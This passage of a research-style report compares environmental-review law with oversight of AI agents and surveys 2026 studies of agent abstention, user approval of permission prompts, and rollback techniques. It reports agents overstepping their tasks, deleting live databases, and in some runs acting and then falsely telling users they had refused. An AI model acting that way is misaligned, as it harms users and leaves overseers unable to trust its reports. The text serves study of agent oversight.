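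Britain's payment rule is a useful model for holding only suspicious actions, but it would miss many of an agent's mistakes. A bank might have grounds to hold a payment if a criminal fooled the agent with a forged invoice, but not if the agent misread a genuine invoice and paid ten times too much, because nobody would have been dishonest. Larger businesses can also agree with their bank to opt out of the rule. When the bank does contact the customer, it needs to reach a person, because the agent that ordered the payment may just repeat its mistake.

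Most of these delays protect the person making the choice. Handgun waits are an exception, because they seem to protect potential victims who never hear about the purchase, since some buyers lose the wish to harm anyone. A company whose agent is deleting former customers' records to save money may still want them deleted two weeks later. In that case, the company's right to reconsider would not help the customers.

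The US lending law gives a right to cancel to some people who didn't make the deal. If a husband borrows against a home that he and his wife own and live in, she can cancel the loan within the three days even if she isn't a borrower, because her share of the home is at stake. The lender must notify her of that right, and it can find her because it has to establish who owns the home before lending. A company may not know whose records its AI agent is about to delete, so it may not be able to notify the people affected.

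## What does environmental review show about public comment before commitment?

A government that plans a highway or sells drilling rights has a similar problem, since it can't list everyone the project will affect. Environmental law requires it to publish the plan and let anyone comment. The main American statute is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970 and covers projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves. Under NEPA, an agency can go ahead with a project that will damage the environment, provided that it has properly considered the damage beforehand.

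### From proposal to lawsuit

An agency first decides how much review its proposal needs. It can use a "categorical exclusion" to exempt a whole type of action that normally has no significant effect on the environment. If a proposal isn't covered by an exclusion and its effects look minor or uncertain, the agency writes a short environmental assessment. The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or to a much longer environmental impact statement. Agencies have usually published this statement as a draft, taken comments from the public and other agencies, and answered them in a final statement before deciding. Opponents who think the review was inadequate can ask a court to set the decision aside.

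*Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, concerned Maine's plan to build a six-berth cargo port on uninhabited Sears Island. The draft environmental impact statement recommended the island over expanding an existing port across the water. The Sierra Club (an environmental group) and several federal agencies replied that the economy would need only two new berths through 2010, and that building on the island would do more harm than the draft estimated. The final statement still recommended the island. Maine got its federal permits, and the Sierra Club sued. By then it had also emerged that the port would require clearing 124 acres of wild land, not the 50 estimated in the final statement.

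Under the current text of NEPA, reproduced by the Department of Energy (2025), an impact statement must cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the project would involve. Courts have read this phrase to require an agency to finish its review before it makes such a commitment.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty whose members are mostly in Europe and Central Asia, requires public participation early, when all options are open. It also guarantees access to environmental information and to the courts, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (2005). Governments don't always consult in time, and EEB (2026), a digest of compliance rulings from the European Environmental Bureau, has a separate heading for participation after construction has started or finished.

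### Finding the point of commitment

The US government sold more than 700 oil and gas leases, covering about 1.3 million acres of national forest in Montana, without preparing an environmental impact statement. It argued that selling a lease disturbs nothing, and that it could restrict what the oil companies did later. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked what the government could still refuse after the sale. Some leases barred any use of the surface without specific approval. Selling these was not yet a commitment, because the government could still refuse every well. Other leases let the government impose reasonable conditions on drilling but not prevent it altogether, so it had to prepare a statement before selling them. The D.C. Circuit had reached the same conclusion about similar leases in *Sierra Club v. Peterson*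 (1983).

The government also said that nobody could predict at the leasing stage where companies would drill. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief For The Federal Respondents In Opposition*, the court answered that an agency unsure of the effects could sell only leases that kept its power to refuse drilling. An agency could therefore postpone its review of the drilling until after the sale only if it kept that power.

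In *Bob Marshall Alliance v. Hodel* (1988), which involved leases in another Montana forest, the Ninth Circuit held that officials must consider not leasing at all, even where they kept the power to refuse every well. Leasing could lead to development that might spoil the area's chance of becoming protected wilderness.

In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit placed the point of commitment even earlier. The Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales, had stopped whaling in the 1920s and wanted to resume. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract promising to seek an international quota for them. It published a draft environmental assessment 17 months later, and the final version found no significant impact. The court held that NOAA had committed itself by signing the contract, and that the promise had probably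 slanted the assessment. NOAA could have avoided this by making its promise conditional on the review's result.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld disagreed. The tribe could not hunt until the International Whaling Commission approved a quota and NOAA issued regulations, so under the test in *Conner* the government could still say no. He thought an assessment made little sense while the quota was so unlikely. The majority had also identified no factual error in the assessment. Kleinfeld warned that if courts punished officials for having preferences, officials would just stop writing them down.

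Kleinfeld's reading fits *Conner* better, but a legal power to refuse does little if officials are no longer willing to use it. This was the issue at Sears Island. The trial judge had declined to stop the work, partly because Maine could later remove the causeway to the island and restore the dredged habitat. Judge Stephen Breyer wrote for the appeals court that the trial judge had overlooked another harm. Officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have barely started, so deciding without the right information puts the environment at risk even if every step is physically reversible. Breyer quoted an earlier ruling on offshore oil, which described each step after a decision as a link in "a chain of bureaucratic commitment." The trial court then halted the work in May 1989, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989).

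### Do comments change decisions?

The comments on Sears Island did not change the choice of site, even though three federal agencies shared the Sierra Club's main concerns. But the comments gave the club a record of specific objections to take to court, though it did not win every ruling there. In a later *Sierra Club v. Marsh* ruling, more than ten years after Maine chose the island, the First Circuit accepted the agencies' analysis of the further development that the port would attract.

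In the Makah case, NOAA changed the terms of the hunt but not its basic decision. After publishing the draft assessment for comment, it signed a new agreement that limited the hunt to the open ocean, apparently to spare a small group of whales that live near the coast all year. It's unclear from the court's opinion whether any comment prompted the change.

The effect of public comments is generally hard to measure. A researcher can compare a draft statement with the final one to see what changed, but not why. The comparison also misses any plan that an agency, expecting criticism, improved or dropped before publishing a draft.

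Comments had no visible effect when the White House's Council on Environmental Quality removed the federal regulations that had governed NEPA reviews since 1978. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports about 108,385 submissions, of which about 90,000 were form letters and 457 were unique. The council adopted the rule unchanged. This was a change of regulations rather than an environmental review, and it depended on a legal question. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order that told the council to issue regulations, and the council concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without that order. The council had also published the rule in "interim final" form before asking for comments, and some commenters called the exercise meaningless because the rule was to take effect 15 days after the comment period closed. The episode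 is therefore weak evidence about comments in general, but it illustrates asking for them when few options remain.

### How much delay, and is it worth it?

In 2020 the council looked at 1,276 impact statements that agencies had completed between 2010 and 2018. The median time from announcing the review to making the decision was three and a half years. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two years for a full statement, though agencies can extend them. The legal scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in 2020 that about one NEPA decision in 450 went to court. Most of these decisions are routine exemptions, so the rate for large, disputed projects must be much higher.

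Some of those projects take a very long time. In *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, Driggs, Thomas and Granier attribute a 17-year delay at an Alaskan gold mine to NEPA reviews and litigation. They are lawyers who have represented mining interests, and they chose an extreme case. The Makah also waited a long time. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Makah Tribal Whale Hunt Chronology*, the agency proposed rules for a hunt in April 2019, some 24 years after the tribe first asked for help. In *Metcalf*, the Ninth Circuit had predicted that a "modest delay" would cause no harm, since the tribe had not hunted for seventy years. In *Anderson v. Evans*, it ruled a later assessment inadequate too.

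The Supreme Court took up the complaint about delay in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of a remote basin. The federal railroad board wrote more than 3,600 pages on the environmental effects and approved the line in December 2021. An appeals court threw out the approval because the board had said too little about the extra drilling and refining the line would bring. According to the extracts in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, construction still had not begun when the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2025. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that all eight participating justices agreed on the result.

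The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what an environmental impact statement covers, and held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that an approval no longer has to be suspended while the agency corrects a flawed review. The Court also thought strict judges had affected projects that nobody sued over, because agencies afraid of litigation wrote ever longer statements. If so, the low rate of lawsuits understates the effect of litigation on projects.

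Critics and defenders of NEPA disagree about the Court's ruling. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that lower courts had turned a duty to study effects into a way to block infrastructure. In *Repealing Environmental Laws Magna Carta*, Lazarus (2025) fears that the Court's reasoning, together with its other recent rulings, could undo environmental protection more broadly.

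The main argument that review improves decisions is that it brings up problems agencies would otherwise overlook. An agency that wants a project has little reason to look for its faults, and the people who commented on Sears Island challenged the forecast on which the six-berth design depended. The opposing argument is that an agency can answer such comments and then do what it always intended, so review mainly causes delay. The Montana leases fit either view. According to Earthjustice's *Oil/Gas Leases Abandoned in Montana's Flathead River Valley*, leases there sat undeveloped from 1982, a judge put them on hold in 1988 for lack of an impact statement, and the oil company Conoco later gave up its leases on 169,000 acres at the request of Montana's senators. Someone who wanted the oil would call that obstruction, while someone who valued the forest would say the delay left time for a better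 decision. These cases don't settle how often review improves a decision, but they give stronger support for holding it before commitment, since a review that starts afterward causes delay and is less likely to change anything.

With the council's regulations gone, each agency follows its own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. How fully the public can comment on a draft may now depend on the agency in charge. The deadline that courts enforced may also be less secure, because the court in *Metcalf* derived it from those regulations. The statute still mentions irreversible commitments, but only as something an impact statement must discuss.

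### Reviewing what an agent may do

AI agents act too often and too quickly for a comment period on each tool call. But a principal usually takes much longer to decide whether to give an agent a credential, a new tool or permission for a class of actions. A review at that stage could cover every later action the permission allows.

*Conner* suggests that review can wait only if someone can still refuse a particular action after the agent has its permission. The token that the PocketOS agent found was like a lease without a veto, because Railway carried out whatever the token's holder ordered. If a token could only request deletions, and the owner had to approve each one, the principal could grant the token now and leave the review until the agent requested a deletion. This works only if the person approving has the time and information to refuse.

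A company using an AI agent can also make a commitment like the contract in *Metcalf*. Suppose it promises investors that the agent will clear out all dormant accounts by June, then asks customers for their views in May. It could still change course, but the promise gives it a reason to conclude that customers' objections don't matter. The company could have made its promise conditional on what it heard, as NOAA could have done with its contract.

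A principal can revoke an agent's access in seconds, but the reasoning in *Marsh* suggests that the decision to grant it can still be hard to reverse. If a company has already dismissed the staff who managed the accounts and rebuilt its software around the agent, a reviewer who finds a problem will be under pressure to approve the agent anyway. The review should come before those changes, even though none of them is permanent.

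Kleinfeld's worry about waste also applies to agents, because companies try out many and abandon some. Categorical exclusions could limit the work. A company could exempt a class of actions that rarely does lasting harm, such as edits to files with saved versions, and review only permissions to delete, pay, publish or disclose. Federal agencies normally look for extraordinary circumstances that take a particular project out of an exempt class. A company's exemption would need a similar exception, for instance when an edit would overwrite the last saved version of a file.

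Comments on a class of actions can help people the company could not have identified. If the company announces that its agent will soon be allowed to delete accounts after two years without a login, a former customer might point out that people store their only copies of tax records in those accounts. The company could then exempt accounts that contain documents, which would also protect customers who never saw the announcement. Those customers would still need notice before the agent deleted their accounts.

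A review can also go out of date. The Sears Island statement was wrong about the acreage soon after the agencies finished it, and an agent can change faster than a building plan. If a company replaces the model behind its agent or connects a new tool, the same token may lead to actions that the earlier review doesn't describe.

NEPA binds federal agencies, so it does not require a private company to consult anyone before giving an AI agent access to its customers' records. A company could copy the procedure voluntarily, but it would be harder to copy the threat that made agencies take comments seriously, which was that a court might set the approval aside. Even that threat is weaker since *Seven County*. Customers who comment on a company's plans for its agent would need comparable leverage, such as a contract term that bars the company from switching on the new permission until it has answered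 them.

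## Do agents stop to ask, and do users catch the mistake?

A company can review an agent's permissions in advance, but a permission to delete accounts allows mistaken deletions as well as correct ones. The last chance to catch a mistake is usually just before the action, when the agent may notice a problem and stop, or its software may ask the user to approve the step. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well agents and users catch mistakes at this point.

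### Knowing when to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents know when not to act. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a contradictory instruction or a tool that fails. The agent should complete the unchanged task, but refuse or ask a question on the changed one. It passes only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that decides at random whether to act would score at most 25%.

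The best of the 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, the models handled 80.6% of tasks correctly when they should have acted, but only 59.1% when they should have held back. They were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only called for a report.

In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models canceled the flight before they mentioned the contradiction, which left the traveler without a flight. When the reason to stop emerged only during a task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the warning sign to the agent.

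In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had refused. A user who believes this claim has no reason to check what the agent did or to challenge it.

The models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Holding back was also the right answer in half of the tasks, far more often than in ordinary work, so an agent that stops too readily would be more of a nuisance in ordinary work than it was in this test.

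*Designing for Doubt* argues that developers reward agents for going ahead. In one widely used database test, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checks it. Some graders of web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that stops and one that leaks a user's credit card. The paper proposes separate software that blocks a step when the agent lacks information, confirmation or authority. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, the software blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions and kept 75 to 92% of the authorized scenarios usable.

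### What the agent can see

An agent can stop for a problem only if something reveals it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, studied requests such as canceling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which takes for granted that only one reservation fits. They call an action licensed if every claim behind it meets at least one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

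- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true, as when a complete search finds one reservation.
- **Resolved:** the agent has asked, and the user has answered, for example by choosing between two reservations.
- **Disclosed:** the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

In their notation, *σ* is the set of situations consistent with what the agent has observed, and *φ* is the set in which the claim is true. The claim is settled if *σ* ⊆ *φ*, meaning it is true in every situation the agent can't rule out. Suppose the claim is that there is only one reservation. If a search returns one reservation but gives a total of two, *σ* and *φ* don't overlap, so the claim is false. If the search returns only the first match, *σ* includes situations with one reservation and with several, so the claim remains open.

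Zhao and colleagues gave agents 16 tasks of this kind, each with an action that the tool described as permanent. They compared 36 earlier agents with three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | How often earlier agents acted | How often the newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
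| The first of two matches, with a note that there may be others | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Most earlier agents could report the search count when asked about it separately, but many still acted on the one reservation they saw. When the count included a second record, the newest models always opened it and then never acted.

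When nothing revealed the second reservation, however, the newest models acted almost as often as when there was only one. Telling them to be careful would not solve this. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same in both situations, it is equally likely to act without asking first in both, because it chooses each step based on what it has read so far. A warning can make it ask more often, but it will then ask just as often when there is only one reservation.

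A warning can also make agents too cautious. Adding one line that told agents to ask if several records fit cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9% when the search counted two matches. But with that line, 16 of the 36 agents acted at most a quarter of the time even when the search showed a single, clear match.

Such a mistake may harm someone who isn't part of the conversation. In a simulated online shop, Zhao and colleagues gave customers a namesake with the same zip code. When the shop's search returned the namesake's account first, 13 earlier agents changed that account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Showing the agents both accounts reduced these errors, but the agents then often revealed the namesake's details to the customer. A search that withheld every account until the customer gave a matching street address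 worked better. When customers knew their address and gave it truthfully, no agent changed the wrong account, and agents completed about as many tasks as when there was no namesake.

Users can also make some mistakes easier to catch by giving a reason. When a user asked to delete a folder that the record showed contained one item, earlier agents that usually acted on such requests went ahead 67% of the time. When the user wrongly added that the folder was empty, they went ahead 28% of the time. But adding "there is only one" to the reservation requests made agents more likely to act on the wrong assumption. Agents may check a claim about the record they are about to change but accept a claim about other records without checking.

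When Zhao and colleagues told 13 earlier agents that an action could be undone, those that had previously held back acted more often. Acting would meet the researchers' standard if the agents then told the user what they had assumed. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search counted a second match, 11 told the user in no more than half of those runs. Software that keeps an action reversible therefore also needs to report the action, because users won't undo a mistake in time if they don't know about it.

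Current products avoid many known accidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each ran unattended, three times, on re-creations of ten destructive incidents. In nine of the ten, neither product did any harm, and in the re-creation of the Replit database deletion, both asked for permission. In the tenth, a placeholder file could pass the user's own check, and both products repeated that incident's deletion in every run. As with the hidden reservation, nothing they checked revealed a problem.

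### Going beyond the task

An agent can also exceed its instructions when it has all the information it needs. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks built from 44 real cases of this. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but the agent posts the user's code there. The test environment did not block such actions, so the agent had to stay within the task on its own.

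Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model and the software around it. The researchers built the tasks around known temptations, so agents probably overstep less often in ordinary jobs. The comparisons between runs are more informative than the overall rate. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference. Agents also didn't overstep significantly less often when doing so would cause direct harm (17.9%) than when it wouldn't (20.8%).

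Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model and the type of task. But asking may not have caused the difference, since an agent that recognizes the limits of its task may be more likely both to ask and to stay within them. An agent that asks about one step can also still overstep at another.

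### How well users check

After an agent asks, the user still has to notice what is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that reviews each command before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

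The testers caught only six commands that the check had missed, so requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the check alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. Fatigue may not explain all of it, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

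Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the experiment while making the automated check the default on most individual and team plans, and it promotes the check as a way to let agents work longer without interruption. The setting was also artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a careless approval. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 89% figure also doesn't account for how many harmless commands the check would have blocked.

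In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behavior but notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice can be consistent with the experiment, since someone who reviews one important change a week is in a different position from someone answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

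In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the whole task, and users see it before work begins, when changing course is easy. They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. But it suggests that people are willing to say no when they have something to judge.

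Many users stop answering prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and other research with software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

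Experienced users seem to supervise agents instead of approving each action. In its February study of agent use, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works when an agent goes wrong gradually, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single command.

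### Asking fewer and better questions

People judge an agent's requests better when the approval prompt gives them more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Some requests looked harmless but broke the user's instructions. For example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

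| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

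Most of the improvement came from adding information. The summary of consequences may have helped more than the full log, but the difference could be due to chance. Even with the summary, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description. Few people would spend half a minute on each of several hundred prompts a day, so better prompts are practical only if there are fewer of them.

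Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people could reduce the number of prompts by setting rules in advance. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 approved or denied each action individually. They approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions, and 12 of them approved one of these that permanently deleted an old work timesheet.

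They did much better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because there were only 18 prompts and they used plain language. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Users can welcome a helpful step they didn't request. For example, 30 of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the approval rate for unrequested actions drops to 32%.

Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, they blocked fewer unrequested actions than the group that decided on each action separately. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-setting group, so this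 comparison is less reliable than one between fully randomized groups. Participants in all groups still reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is poor evidence that a user has caught the mistakes.

*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action is recoverable. This would direct users' attention to the actions that most need it if the label is right, but Waghmare and Sufi's ratings showed that a tool's name is often not enough to determine whether an action is recoverable. A label could also backfire if users approve anything marked "recoverable" without reading further, much as Zhao's agents acted more freely when they had an undo command.

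Denying permission for one step may not prevent the outcome either, because agents generally look for another way to reach the same goal. This is useful if the user objected only to the method. But a manager who refuses a command to delete old accounts may want to keep the accounts, and the agent could soon ask her to approve a different command that would also delete them. Her refusal should apply to any command that would delete the accounts.

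*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that organizations plant known errors among an agent's requests to test whether reviewers still catch them. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output. This would rule out a manager who has promised to cut storage costs by June, but a reviewer from another department would still have only the information available within the company.

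People also control agents in ways other than approval. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides approving actions, the developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Limits and plans are the most useful of these for irreversible actions because they take effect before the agent does anything.

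### What approval adds to a right to contest

Approval creates the pause before execution that people need to challenge an action in advance. It can also produce a record of what the agent proposed, what the software showed the principal and who agreed. If someone later complains, that record helps establish who is responsible.

But a click on an approval prompt is weak evidence that anyone considered the complaint in advance. If a company answers a former customer by saying that an employee approved the deletion, it should also have to show what the employee saw and how many other prompts she answered that day. If the prompt gave only the name of a script, she had no way of knowing whom the deletion would harm.

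The earlier model of a holding period can be used to estimate roughly how much these checks could shorten the hold. With a 2% chance of a mistake and no redress, the best hold was six days. If users caught 13.6% of the mistakes before the hold began, as in Anthropic's experiment, the best hold would still be 5.7 days. If an automated check caught 89%, it would fall to about 1.5 days. User approval at the rate in the experiment therefore can't replace a hold, but a good automated check could make a much shorter one sufficient.

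That shorter hold would be justified only for mistakes the check can detect. Anthropic's check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment, and compares them with what the user wanted. It might allow a deletion the company wants even if a former customer still needs the records. In all of these experiments, actions were judged by the user's instructions or by whether they were plainly dangerous, and the people affected were not asked whether they objected.

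Like approval, these checks protect outsiders only when their interests match the principal's. In the simulated shop, the address check protected the namesake because the customer didn't want the namesake's account changed either. When the principal wants the harmful action, outsiders need their own way to object during the pause.

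## How can software keep an action reversible?

An objection during or after that pause is useful only if the action can still be stopped or undone. Engineers make this possible by saving what they need to restore the earlier state, or by postponing the irreversible step. Most of these techniques come from databases and are decades old. Researchers have recently adapted them to AI agents and measured how well they work.

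### Saving the old state

A snapshot records files or a database at one moment so that someone can return to it later. Modern file systems make this efficient by copying only what changes afterward. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves an agent's files and running programs between steps. On nine system-administration tasks, the software added 1% to completion time, while ordinary full snapshots added 20%.

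A backup may restore only part of what was lost, as happened in July 2026 after an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). Recovery tools also miss changes they don't track. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran scripted agent mistakes and then tried to recover the files. The usual restore commands in Git, a program that stores versions of files, left a median of 73 differences, partly because Git ignores files it hasn't been told to track. A more thorough cleanup still failed when the agent had changed file permissions. Cordon's own rollback took about four milliseconds, and the task could resume in all 15 trials.

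*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier point on their own, with a note about what went wrong. In one task, an agent used a wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files. When it carried on, it made new damaged files that didn't match the originals. When it started over, it got the files back but lost its earlier repairs. Rewinding to just before the mistake restored the files and kept the repairs. Of 50 runs that had become stuck, agents completed 30% by rewinding and 8% by continuing. But AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo a sent message.

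Soft deletion, which delays erasure, needs no separate copy, but it protects people only if every way of deleting data includes the delay. Railway did not have the delay on every one when the PocketOS agent deleted the database.

### Postponing the final step

Delayed sending holds a message in an outbox for a set time. Canceling it before then leaves nothing to repair, because the recipient never sees it. Email services offer this as "undo send", usually for a few seconds, which is long enough for a sender who spots a mistake but not for an outsider who would first have to learn that the message exists.

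Staging keeps a whole task reversible by holding back its effects until they have been checked. Cordon puts the agent's file changes in a private copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox, then checks them together and either releases or discards them. In one test, a cleanup command stayed within the folder where the agent was allowed to work, so checking only its location would have let it through. Cordon discarded the deletion because the private copy showed that it would remove more files than a set limit allowed.

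Cordon stopped all 45 harmful workflows in the experiment, while adaptations of existing defenses stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around risks that emerge over several steps, which favors a system that checks the steps together. When users approved every request, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26, including the wait for approval. Staging works less well if other people change the original files in the meantime. The software then has to merge the versions, start again or overwrite someone's work.

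Escrow suits payments. A third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, and can return it if they don't. The seller has to wait, and someone has to settle any dispute. Escrow can't help with things that can't be held and returned, such as a secret the buyer has already read.

Two-phase commit prevents a change from taking effect in one system but not another. A coordinating program first sends every system a request to prepare the change. Each system that can make the change locks the relevant data and votes yes. If all vote yes, the coordinator instructs them to make the change final. Otherwise, they drop it. A bank can use this to make sure money never leaves one account without reaching the other.

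The locks used in two-phase commit keep other users waiting, and if the coordinator fails after the vote, the systems may have to wait until it recovers. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* adds that sharing a lock between systems takes a lot of resources and can be impossible when the network between them fails. Every participant must also support the preparation step, which airlines, hotels and email services generally don't offer to a stranger's agent. Once the change is final, two-phase commit provides no way to undo it.

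### Sagas and the order of steps

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed avoiding locks held throughout a long transaction by splitting it into smaller transactions *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which becomes final when it finishes. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating step *C*ᵢ that can make up for it. If the process fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, so the full history is *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁. Other people can see and react to each step before the saga is over.

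Suppose an agent books a trip in this order:

| Step | Compensating step | Cost of abandoning the trip after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve a car | Cancel for free | $0 |
| 2. Reserve a hotel | Cancel for a $40 fee | $40 |
| 3. Buy a $600 nonrefundable flight | None | $640 |
| 4. Email the host the arrival time | None, though a correction can follow | $640, and the host may have made plans |

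Engineers call step 3 the pivot. The agent can abandon the trip before this step at a cost of at most $40. Every later step should be one the agent can retry until it succeeds, such as sending the email.

Suppose that each of the three bookings has a 10% chance of being unavailable, and that the traveler won't go unless she gets all of them. If the agent buys the flight first, then reserves the hotel and then the car, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 × $600 + 0.9 × 0.1 × $640), or about $106. If it reserves the car, then the hotel, and buys the flight last, the only possible loss is the hotel fee, and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × $40, or about $3. Doing the irreversible step last avoids almost all of the loss.

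Two irreversible steps can't both come last, so if the traveler also wants an $80 nonrefundable concert ticket, the agent has to buy either the ticket or the flight first. Buying A before B risks an expected loss of (1 − *p*ₐ)*p*ᵦ*L*ₐ, where *p* is the chance that a purchase fails and *L* is its price. If the concert is sold out half the time and buying the $600 flight fails 10% of the time, buying the ticket first risks 0.5 × 0.1 × $80 = $4, while buying the flight first risks 0.9 × 0.5 × $600 = $270. The agent should therefore start with the purchase that is cheaper and more likely to fail. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) explains that software on the agent's side can't remove the remaining risk, because only the sellers' own systems could make the two purchases succeed or fail together.

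The researchers also tested whether emails were sent when an agent abandoned the task they belonged to. In 500 such cases, a saga that relied on compensation sent 400 emails, and returning to a saved checkpoint and replaying the steps sent 200. Atomix, which held each email until the rest of the task was settled, sent none. In a comparison where the task succeeded, it delivered all 500. But when the researchers labeled the email as the wrong kind of action, 300 were sent, so the protection depends on someone classifying the action correctly beforehand.

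Several systems now plan how to compensate for an agent's actions. *SagaLLM* (2025) pairs the steps of an agent's task with compensating steps and tracks which steps depend on others. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) first retries a failed step or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it undoes the completed steps, starting with those that depend on others. *POLAR* (2026) produces the recovery sequence before the action, so that whoever approves the action can inspect it. If the sequence ended with "email an apology", they would see that the action isn't really reversible.

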